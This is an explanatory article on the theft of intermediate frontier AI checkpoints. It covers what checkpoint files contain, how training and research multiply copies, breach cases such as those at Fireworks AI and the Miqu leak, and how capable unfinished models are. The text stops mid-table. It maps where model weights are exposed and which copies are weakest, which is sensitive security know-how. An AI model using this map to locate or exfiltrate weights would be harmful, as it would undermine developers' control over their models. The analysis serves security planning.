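# Theft of partially trained and intermediate frontier AI checkpoints

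## What a training checkpoint is and what it contains

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model at one moment of its training. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, train each one for weeks or months on thousands of processors. They save the model's state repeatedly so that a crash does not force them to start over. Their researchers save many more checkpoints from experiments. Each checkpoint is a set of files, and a thief who took one would usually have an unfinished model. Its value would depend on how far training had progressed and what the thief could add to the model.

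### Weights, steps and the optimizer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture is the function's form (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect), and its weights are the numbers used in its calculations. Training is the search for good values for the weights. Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and has suitable hardware can run the model.

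At each step of training, the model receives a batch of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. The loss measures how poor those predictions were. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Software then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says the largest model was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which implies at least about 350,000 steps.

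How far the weights move at each step depends on the learning rate, which developers vary over the run according to a learning-rate schedule. DeepSeek raised the rate over roughly the first 2,000 steps, held it at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run, and lowered it to a tenth of that near the end. During this last phase, called decay or annealing, the smaller steps let the weights settle into a good solution instead of jittering around it, and the loss drops quickly.

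For years the standard optimizer for language models has been Adam, along with its close variant AdamW. Adam does not act on the latest gradient alone. For each weight w it keeps two running averages, m and v. Writing g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, and leaving out some small corrections, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight moves at close to full speed when its gradients keep pointing the same way and hardly moves when they keep changing sign. The optimizer state consists of m and v, two numbers for every weight in the model. DeepSeek set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95 where it used AdamW. With those settings, m and v are averages over roughly the last ten and twenty steps, so they record how the weights were moving just before the save.

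### The stages of a run and what each leaves behind

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models, so their training stages are easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that begins with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict general text. The checkpoints a developer saves during this stage are mid-run checkpoints. They can continue a passage of text, with skill that depends on when they were saved, but their training is unfinished.

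Mid-training follows. In Olmo 3 it covers 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pre-training amount. The laboratory chose them to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Developers use the term "mid-training" loosely. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some use it for adding languages and long documents, others for a gradual shift in the data, and others for the fall in the learning rate. *ReMiT* (2026) combines two of these meanings, describing mid-training as the stage when better data is introduced while the learning rate drops from its plateau to nearly zero. In what follows, mid-training means a late stretch of pre-training on a smaller amount of higher-quality data, usually during the decay phase.

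Continued pre-training can look much like mid-training from outside. According to Tu and colleagues, a developer in mid-training keeps some of the original data and carries over the learning rate from the main run, whereas continued pre-training extends a model on new data without regard to the original optimizer state or data proportions. A thief who trained a stolen model further on whatever text was available would be doing continued pre-training.

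Pre-training and mid-training produce a base model, which can combine checkpoints from more than one training run. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (a parameter here means one weight), the developer ran mid-training twice in parallel and averaged the weights of several checkpoints, a technique called checkpoint merging. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to handle long documents.

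Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Ettinger and colleagues first trained theirs on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. They made several finished models from one base: a model that reasons at length, a model that answers directly, and a set of research models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's procedure produces still more models. The company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained one unified model to reproduce their behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

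Most of the work on Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came before post-training. The base model took about 47 of the roughly 56 days, and post-training took the other 9. Frontier companies may well divide their budgets differently, since they spend heavily on reinforcement learning. The Olmo figures also leave out the research that came before the run.

### Inside the files

A developer who wants to resume a training run exactly must save the full training state, not just the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the system that the Chinese company ByteDance uses to save and load checkpoints, lists what this state includes. The memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) holds the weights, a more precise copy of the weights, and the two averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. Ordinary memory holds the current step number and the states of the learning-rate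 schedule, the random-number generator and the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model.

A checkpoint does not contain the training data, the training code or the plans for later stages. The data loader's state marks a position in the data, and in ByteDance's design the loader also holds a small buffer of text waiting to fill the next batch, but the trillions of training tokens are stored elsewhere.

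A weights-only file is enough to run the model, test it or start post-training with a fresh optimizer. A developer resuming an interrupted run would also want the optimizer state, because resuming without it can cause large spikes in loss, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

A checkpoint of a large model is usually stored as multiple files, because the training software splits the model across many GPUs and each GPU writes its own piece, or shard. ByteDance's system adds a global metadata file that records where each shard belongs, so a different number of machines can load the checkpoint later.

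The full state is much larger than the weights because the optimizer stores extra numbers for each one. Developers commonly do most of the calculation with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. These are too coarse to register the tiny change that a single step makes to a weight, so the optimizer also keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. Adam's two averages take another 4 bytes each. This adds up to 14 bytes per parameter, the total given by Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *TierCheck* and also in *FastPersist* (2024). The figure of 12 bytes for the optimizer's share goes back at least to *ZeRO* (2019). Gradients also take up memory during training, but the software computes them afresh at every step, so it doesn't need to save them.

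Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of one that ByteDance's engineers trained on 8,960 GPUs. The weights come to 405 billion × 2 bytes, or about 0.8 terabytes (TB). The full state comes to 405 billion × 14 bytes, or about 5.7 TB, seven times as much. The step count, the schedule and the rest hardly affect the sum. Other choices of optimizer and number format give other totals for the same model:

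| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Adam: 16-bit weights, 32-bit master copy, 32-bit averages | 14 | 5.67 TB |
| The same without the 16-bit weights | 12 | 4.86 TB |
| Adam with 16-bit averages | 10 | 4.05 TB |
| Muon with one 32-bit average | 10 | 4.05 TB |
| Adam with 8-bit averages | 8 | 3.24 TB |
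| Adam with 16-bit weights and averages, no master copy | 6 | 2.43 TB |

The 12-byte version omits the 16-bit weights but loses no information, since anyone can recover them by rounding the master copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this count to put a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at about 840 gigabytes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek kept Adam's averages in 16 bits with no visible loss of quality, though it left the master copy at 32. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) describes earlier work that stored the averages in 8 bits. The 6-byte version appears in *M+Adam* (2026), but the experiments stop at a billion parameters, so the paper is weak evidence about frontier practice.

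Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one average per weight, while Adam keeps two. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) reports that Muon stores as much state as the simplest momentum methods. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most of its weights and AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that take in and output tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that when DeepSeek later added a new kind of component to the design, it chose another single-average method for it because Adam would have substantially enlarged the optimizer state. If other developers also move to single-average methods, 14 bytes per parameter will start to look like an upper figure.

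The weights can also shrink, mostly at the end of training. During post-training, DeepSeek adapted most of DeepSeek-V4's weights to a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight. For the largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, this roughly means a reduction from 3.2 TB at 16 bits to under 1 TB. A full training state of the same model from the middle of pre-training, at 10 bytes per parameter, would take up 16 TB.

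### What a thief might take

A mid-run checkpoint is saved during the main training run, before pre-training is complete, and may or may not include the optimizer state. A finished base model has completed pre-training but has had no post-training, so it continues text capably but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. A post-training checkpoint can be anything from an early attempt at instruction-following to the version on sale. It can also be a specialist or a helpful-only model that the developer never meant to release.

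A research snapshot comes from an experiment or a side branch. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, pre-trained fairly small 24-layer models, chose a checkpoint of each design, restored its weights and optimizer state, and trained it on about 10 billion more tokens of long documents. Such work produces models that nobody will sell. Some are tiny, and some may be branches of the main run with a single setting changed.

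Having any of these files is different from having access to a running model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to customers it has vetted. Both groups use the model by sending requests to a service, without having the files themselves, and Anthropic can monitor requests, decline them or close the account. Someone with the files could run the model on private machines, where none of those controls apply, and could also train it further. Outsiders seldom have even service access to unfinished models, although Anthropic lets external evaluators test different iterations before release.

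### Why weights are the thing to guard

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, makes the case for concentrating on weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, information security and government. It argues that weights combine all the expensive inputs to a model, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

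RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. An architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended the framework to methods and know-how, which a company cannot secure as a single digital object because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

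This reasoning is simplest for a fully trained model. A mid-run checkpoint contains only part of the costly work. It costs as little to run as the finished model but is weaker, and to improve it the thief would have to pay for more training and find suitable data and a recipe (the data mix, schedule, settings and methods that together produce a model). The argument from ease of protection also changes. Customers can use a finished model through a narrow interface, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities that serve trained models, at the top of RAND's five security levels. During training, by contrast, software has to read and write the entire state repeatedly, and staff pass checkpoints on to testing and post-training, so copies multiply. A full training state also holds information that the finished product lacks. How much of a frontier model's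 value a thief would get from unfinished weights therefore depends on how capable they already are and how much of the missing work someone could do without the developer's data and recipe.

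## How training and research multiply the copies

Developers save checkpoints mainly because large clusters often fail. The GPUs in a training run pool their gradients at every step, so one failed GPU stops all the others, and the run loses whatever it has learned since the last checkpoint. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

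Over the 54 days (1,296 hours), an unexpected interruption came every 3.1 hours on average, and hardware faults alone came about every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure appears to be 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

### How often to save

Saving rarely means redoing a lot of work after each failure, and saving often means stopping a lot. Call the pause for one save δ, the mean time between failures M and the interval between saves T. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and so costs T/2 of work. The share of time lost is then:

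lost share = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the slope, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly rule. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, traces it to work by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. With Meta's 3.1 hours (186 minutes) between failures and a one-minute save, T is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. At that interval, a 54-day run would write about 4,000 checkpoints.

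Even at the best interval, such a run would lose about 10 per cent of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. Meta reported more than 90 per cent effective training time, including restarts, so each save probably paused the GPUs for well under a minute. Faster saving leads to more checkpoints, but the best interval shrinks only with the square root of the pause. A five-second pause would shorten the interval to about five and a half minutes and raise the number of writes to about 14,000.

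The rule leaves out restart time. *SPARe* gives a version for clusters where restarts are the main overhead, T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R)), where R is the restart time. With the Llama figures and a ten-minute restart, T is 21 minutes, so the correction makes little difference.

Engineers don't always follow the rule. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs. Runs there ended abnormally about once every 56 hours, and a save took an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval was about 45 minutes. For most of the run, the team saved every 2.2 hours instead, and Lablup's monitoring detected 523 saves over 55 days. The longer interval raised the share of time lost only from about 1.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The formula is therefore a guide to how many checkpoints are worth saving, and the real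 number can easily be a third of that.

Larger clusters also increase the number of checkpoints, because failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of GPUs. The newest figures come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, as Meta's did for Llama 3, that is one interruption about every two and a half hours. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so the machines had become more reliable, but the larger cluster offset that improvement.

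For 100,000 GPUs, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes, which it describes once as an estimate and once as production data. Scaling up the failure rate from the smaller job would instead give one about every 50 minutes. At either rate, a system that needs ten minutes to restart would lose a lot of training time. With a failure every 18 minutes, it would have only eight minutes left to train between failures, or 44 per cent of the time.

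Saving after every step would avoid most of the lost work, but full checkpoints are too large for that. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes another fast-recovery system, explains that memory and disks usually can't store a whole checkpoint within one step, and that the network to storage often has less bandwidth than the one between GPUs. Engineers therefore keep spare copies closer to the processors.

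### Where one save goes

In the Solar Open run, each machine saved a checkpoint by copying its shard of the weights and optimizer state from GPU memory to a staging area in its ordinary memory, then sending the shard over a network to shared storage. The shards totaled about 1.3 terabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, close to the 12 to 14 bytes of a full Adam state. The machines set aside the staging area at the start of training and reused it for every save, so the latest shard probably stayed there until the next one overwrote it.

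When a job resumed, each machine also read about 200 gigabytes of checkpoint and training data into its page cache, the memory in which an operating system keeps recently used files. In some cases, Lablup found machines reusing data still cached from an earlier session, so parts of a checkpoint can evidently remain in memory after the job that loaded them ends.

Other systems write checkpoints first to disks inside the training machines and copy the files to remote storage later. Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold the entire model and optimizer state and train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. After restarting, that replica fetches the current state from a healthy one, which places it in ordinary memory for the transfer. Because recovery does not depend on storage, Salpekar and colleagues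 can write a checkpoint to remote storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, although failures come almost twice as often.

That reduces the number of stored files but increases the number of live copies. At every moment, 10 to 20 complete training states exist in memory, and the design places different replicas in different data-centre buildings. With a failure every 18 minutes, machines would routinely transfer a full state about 80 times a day. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model of 2 trillion parameters on the 32,000-GPU job. At 14 bytes per parameter, each transfer for that model would be 28 terabytes, and a security team watching for large movements of data would have to distinguish a theft from these routine transfers.

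### Which copies last

Copies in memory and staging areas are short-lived, so a thief would have to be inside the cluster at the right time, and would also have to gather the shards from many machines. A stored checkpoint is a better target because it stays in one place for weeks or years and comes with the metadata needed to reassemble it. The risk of theft therefore depends more on how many checkpoints a developer keeps than on how many it writes.

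Developers don't have to delete many checkpoints to save space. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 had a capacity of 240 petabytes. Four thousand full checkpoints of the 405-billion-parameter model, at 5.7 terabytes each, would take up 23 petabytes, less than a tenth of that. The system also had to store training data, and Meta doesn't give its deletion policy, but it says checkpoints are for debugging as well as recovery. An engineer who notices a sudden rise in loss may want to go back to checkpoints from days earlier to look for the cause.

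In the system that Wan and colleagues describe, ByteDance keeps every checkpoint, and it gives traceability as the reason. New checkpoints go to fast solid-state drives. After a set period, software moves them to slower hard disks and redirects the original file paths so that they still work. In the Solar Open run, the 523 saves totaled about 680 terabytes, while storage use grew by about 510 terabytes, which Lablup attributes mainly to accumulating checkpoints. If checkpoints were the only cause, the team kept about three quarters of what it saved.

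An open project may keep checkpoints as a record for others. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model, trained on 480 GPUs, whose developers saved 360 checkpoints. They resumed training from the most recent one whenever hardware failed, which happened almost every week.

Backups add more copies. A prudent developer stores at least some checkpoints at a second site, because a fire or a faulty deletion command could otherwise destroy months of work. Each backup has its own administrators and access rules. Developers publish little about their backups, so any count of them is a guess.

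### Copies for testing and side branches

Developers use checkpoints for recovery and also to test throughout training whether the model is improving as planned. The machines that run the tests need the weights. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs typically download a new checkpoint shortly after it appears, according to Wan and colleagues. A second copy, which may contain only the weights, then exists on machines outside the training cluster, often where different staff can access it.

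Some new model files come from combining old ones. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the last phase of Llama 3's pre-training to produce the final base model. In post-training, it also averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. Merging requires all the source models to be available at the same time, and it adds another model to those already stored.

Side branches of a training run also produce complete training states. Meta built a code expert by branching off the main pre-training run and continuing on a trillion tokens, more than 85 per cent of them code. It then used this model to collect high-quality code annotations for later rounds of post-training. A checkpoint from such a branch is as large as the flagship model and shares most of its training history, but it may be stored in a project folder under another name.

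Post-training multiplies models even faster. Meta went through six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, and in each round it trained new versions on example answers and then on human preferences. It also trained a reward model, which scores answers, starting from the pre-trained checkpoint, so the reward model contained a slightly altered copy of the base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta collected preference data by deploying multiple models after each round and showing annotators answers from two different ones. Every model in that comparison had to run on a server. When Meta needed synthetic training examples, it sometimes used the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill, which gave it a reason to keep models that were not the best overall.

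### Reinforcement learning sends out fresh weights

Reinforcement learning changes the pattern because the model has to produce its own training material. One group of machines, the trainer, updates the weights. Another group runs the model on problems and collects its answers, which are often long chains of reasoning or sessions using software tools. After every update or every few updates, the trainer sends new weights to the second group so that the answers come from a recent version.

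In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released checkpoint-engine, a program for this step that can update its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 on thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Fast updates reduce the time the machines sit idle. They matter for security because normal operation repeatedly sends the full weights of a frontier-scale model across a large fleet.

In 2025 Prime Intellect, a US company, trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with the help of computers that volunteers and other contributors ran around the world. Relay servers sent each new version of the weights to these machines over the internet. The company published the model, so it didn't need to keep the weights secret. A developer with a valuable secret model would be unlikely to choose this arrangement. But INTELLECT-2 shows that reinforcement learning can work with slow and distant inference machines,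 so a closed developer short of GPUs might spread the work over several sites that it owns or rents.

The copies on reinforcement-learning machines usually contain weights without optimizer state, and each new version replaces the last. These models have been through all of pre-training and some of post-training, whereas most files in the pre-training archive are from much earlier. Replacing copies quickly therefore gives less protection here, because a thief who captured any one version near the end of training would have something close to the finished product.

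### Experiments

Most research computing goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It estimated that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of that, and that most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. The estimate covers one company and one year and relies partly on indirect evidence, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold despite a fair amount of error.

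The number of checkpoints that research produces depends on the size of the experiments as well as their share of computing. Most experiments are small, because researchers want to test many ideas before committing to an expensive run. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If researchers scale both together, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a hundredth of the computation. The computation for one flagship run would then be enough for 100 experiments on models a tenth the size. If researchers kept just one checkpoint from each, they would have 100 files with ten times the combined volume of one flagship checkpoint.

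Many such experiments are ablations, in which researchers change or remove one ingredient, such as a data source, and compare the results. A rival can learn from even a small ablation model, and what the rival learns depends on what else is stored with the model.

### A worked inventory

No frontier developer has published a count of its checkpoints, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a company uses the Adam optimizer to pre-train a trillion-parameter model for 60 days. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full training state takes up 14 terabytes. The 16-bit weights alone take up 2 terabytes.

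The cluster fails every two and a half hours, like Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, and each save pauses training for 30 seconds. The Young–Daly interval between saves is therefore about 12 minutes. The company rounds this up to 15 and writes 5,760 checkpoints. It keeps 240 of them, one for every six hours of training, and deletes the rest within days. It backs up one in ten of the kept checkpoints at a second site and stores another copy of the weights from all 240 for testing.

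The remaining assumptions follow the practices described above. Five side branches, including parallel mid-training runs and a code expert, leave 20 full states each. The company makes ten merged models and runs six rounds of post-training with ten candidates per round. Its researchers run 100 experiments on models with 100 billion parameters and 1,000 on models with 10 billion, and keep five full states from each experiment. By the scaling argument above, these experiments together use slightly more computation than the main run, which is a conservative assumption compared with Epoch's estimate.

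| Source | Files kept | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 240 | 14 TB | 3,360 TB |
| Backups at a second site | 24 | 14 TB | 336 TB |
| Evaluation copies, weights only | 240 | 2 TB | 480 TB |
| Side branches | 100 | 14 TB | 1,400 TB |
| Merged models, weights only | 10 | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Post-training candidates, weights only | 60 | 2 TB | 120 TB |
| Experiments with 100 billion parameters | 500 | 1.4 TB | 700 TB |
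| Experiments with 10 billion parameters | 5,000 | 0.14 TB | 700 TB |
| All | 6,174 | | 7,116 TB |

The first six rows contain 674 full-size copies of the model or its close relatives. The table leaves out short-lived copies: the 5,520 deleted saves, the states in memory and the copies on machines used for reinforcement learning. If 200 eight-GPU servers each ran the model with 8-bit weights, they would hold another 200 copies of 1 terabyte each at any moment, and sending 5,000 updates to every server would take a million deliveries of weights over the course of training.

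The most uncertain assumption is how many checkpoints the company keeps. If it kept three quarters of its saves, as the Solar Open figures suggest, the main run alone would leave about 4,300 full states, which would take up about 60 petabytes. If it kept one checkpoint a day, it would have 60 checkpoints. The estimated number of experiments could also be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

The total overstates the number of separate targets. Two hundred and forty files in one storage system, with one set of permissions, are close to a single target, because someone who can read one can probably read them all. A single copy on a poorly guarded test server, however, gives an attacker another way in. It would be more useful to count the systems that hold full-size weights and list the people and programs that can read them. This example has at least six such systems: the training cluster,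 its main storage, the second site, the evaluation machines, the servers for annotators and the reinforcement-learning fleet. Outside testers, cloud providers and early customers could add more.

The copies also differ greatly in age. Only 24 of the 240 main-run checkpoints date from the last six days of pre-training. The 60 post-training candidates are the closest to the finished product and the easiest to move, and they take up less than 2 per cent of the storage in the table.

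### Recorded cases

In October 2026 intruders reached unfinished models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Its first bulletin said the intruder had reached secrets, such as access keys, that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks said at that point that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

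The company revised this on 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. It said the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In a second intrusion, on 24 October, someone used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program there. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files.

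The published accounts do not identify the incomplete models' owners, sizes or stages of training. They also do not establish whether the files included optimizer states, or whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them. Fireworks mainly runs open models, so many of the incomplete models may have been customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download. The intruders may not have been after the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group and linked the attack to "LLMjacking", the theft and resale of access to running models. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

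In an earlier leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model named Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and the leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model of this size shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Miqu was a superseded intermediate model, not a snapshot from an unfinished run, but the case shows how a model can leak through someone the developer willingly gave it to.

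A third case involved an outside partner and access to a model, but no reported copying of weights. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that members of a private online forum were using its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor evaluating Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). A source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

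None of these is a confirmed theft of a mid-run checkpoint from a frontier developer, but a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice. An intruder with valid credentials can also look like a legitimate user. Uber, one of the companies affected through Fireworks, said its alerts did not go off when someone used the vendor's credentials to read driver's licence data.

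Victims also learn the extent of a breach slowly. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks first told Notion, a software company, about a small set of data on 2 November. That data turned out to be synthetic test material. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the full extent, a month after discovering the first intrusion.

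Whether a theft becomes public also depends on who has a reason to disclose it. Uber notified state attorneys general because its breach exposed personal information, but the theft of model weights would not ordinarily trigger the same duty. Miqu became public because someone posted it online, whereas a government or competitor that had obtained a checkpoint for its own use would gain nothing by announcing it.

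## How capable an unfinished model is

The intruders at Fireworks reached "incomplete models", whose value to a thief depends first on what they can already do. Open developers have published enough intermediate checkpoints to give a fair estimate of this. A model gains most of its general knowledge during the long first stage of pre-training, and much of its skill in mathematics and reasoning later, in mid-training and post-training. A mid-run checkpoint is also somewhat better than its test scores suggest, and someone with several checkpoints from the same run can recover part of that hidden quality by averaging them.

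### What the scaling law predicts

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers increase its size and its training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula, now called the Chinchilla scaling law, to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set the scale of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

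In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the team had rounded its published results too coarsely. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the training data reduces the third term by 22 per cent.

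Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens. At that size, the second term stays at 0.044 throughout training, while the third falls from 0.072 after a tenth of the data to 0.031 after all of it. The last column below gives the size of a smaller model that would reach the same loss if trained on all 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Share of the tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent fully trained model |
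|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.934 | 61 billion parameters |
| 50% | 1.902 | 240 billion |
| 90% | 1.894 | 370 billion |
| 100% | 1.893 | 405 billion |

By this measure, a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the training run is about as good as a finished model less than a sixth of its size. A checkpoint from the halfway point matches a finished model somewhat more than half its size, and the last tenth of the data hardly changes the loss.

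These are rough estimates. The formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the calculation extends it about 25-fold in size and 31-fold in data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, describes the Chinchilla approach as widely used, but it is less accurate far outside the range it was fitted on. In the tests of *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, the Chinchilla law's errors there were about three to seven times as large as those inside the range. The uncertainty in E alone is 0.03, although E cancels out when comparing two points of the same run. The gap between the first and last rows is small with either set of constants, at 0.066 with DeepMind's original ones and 0.041 with the corrected ones.

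The formula describes completed runs, so the first row gives the loss of a model whose developer planned to stop at 1.56 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate accordingly. A checkpoint saved at that point in a longer run, while the learning rate was still high, would have a higher loss.

### Why a small difference in loss can matter a great deal

A drop in loss of 0.041 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 4 per cent higher, on a geometric average. In the example above, this average rises from 14.5 to 15.1 per cent. Such a small drop can hide a large improvement on hard tokens, because loss is averaged over all tokens and many are easy, such as the second half of a common word. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on reasoning, and the model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 2 to 50 per cent. The average loss falls by only ln(25)/100,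 or 0.032.

Errors also compound in long tasks, so a modest improvement in each step can triple the score. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it solves the whole problem 36 per cent of the time.

Test scores can also understate progress, since a checkpoint that scores near zero may already have learned part of what the task requires. Ettinger and colleagues report that models trained with little computing power often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. For small models, the Olmo developers therefore measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which rises before the model starts choosing that answer.

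### Scores along open training runs

EleutherAI's Pythia and LLM360's Amber, both from 2023, were early series of public checkpoints that let outsiders follow a model through training. They predate today's elaborate mid-training, so newer series are a better guide to what a thief would find now.

*How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on writing instructions for practical tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 after 1 per cent of its pre-training steps, 4.7 after 10 per cent, 7.1 after 20 per cent, 8.8 after 80 per cent and 10.4 at the end of pre-training. The gains slowed much as the scaling law would suggest. Mid-training then raised the score to 22.3, using less than 4 per cent as many tokens as pre-training, and post-training raised it to 27.4. The last pre-training checkpoint had been trained on more than 95 per cent of the tokens, but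 a thief who took it would have had a model that scored only 38 per cent as high as the finished one.

The same pattern appears across developers. Ettinger and colleagues tested several open models on the same benchmarks before and after mid-training. Marin is an open project based at Stanford, *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model built for many languages, and K2-V2 is the 70-billion-parameter successor to LLM360's K2. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and each of the other two columns combines several tests.

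| Model | Extra tokens in mid-training | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
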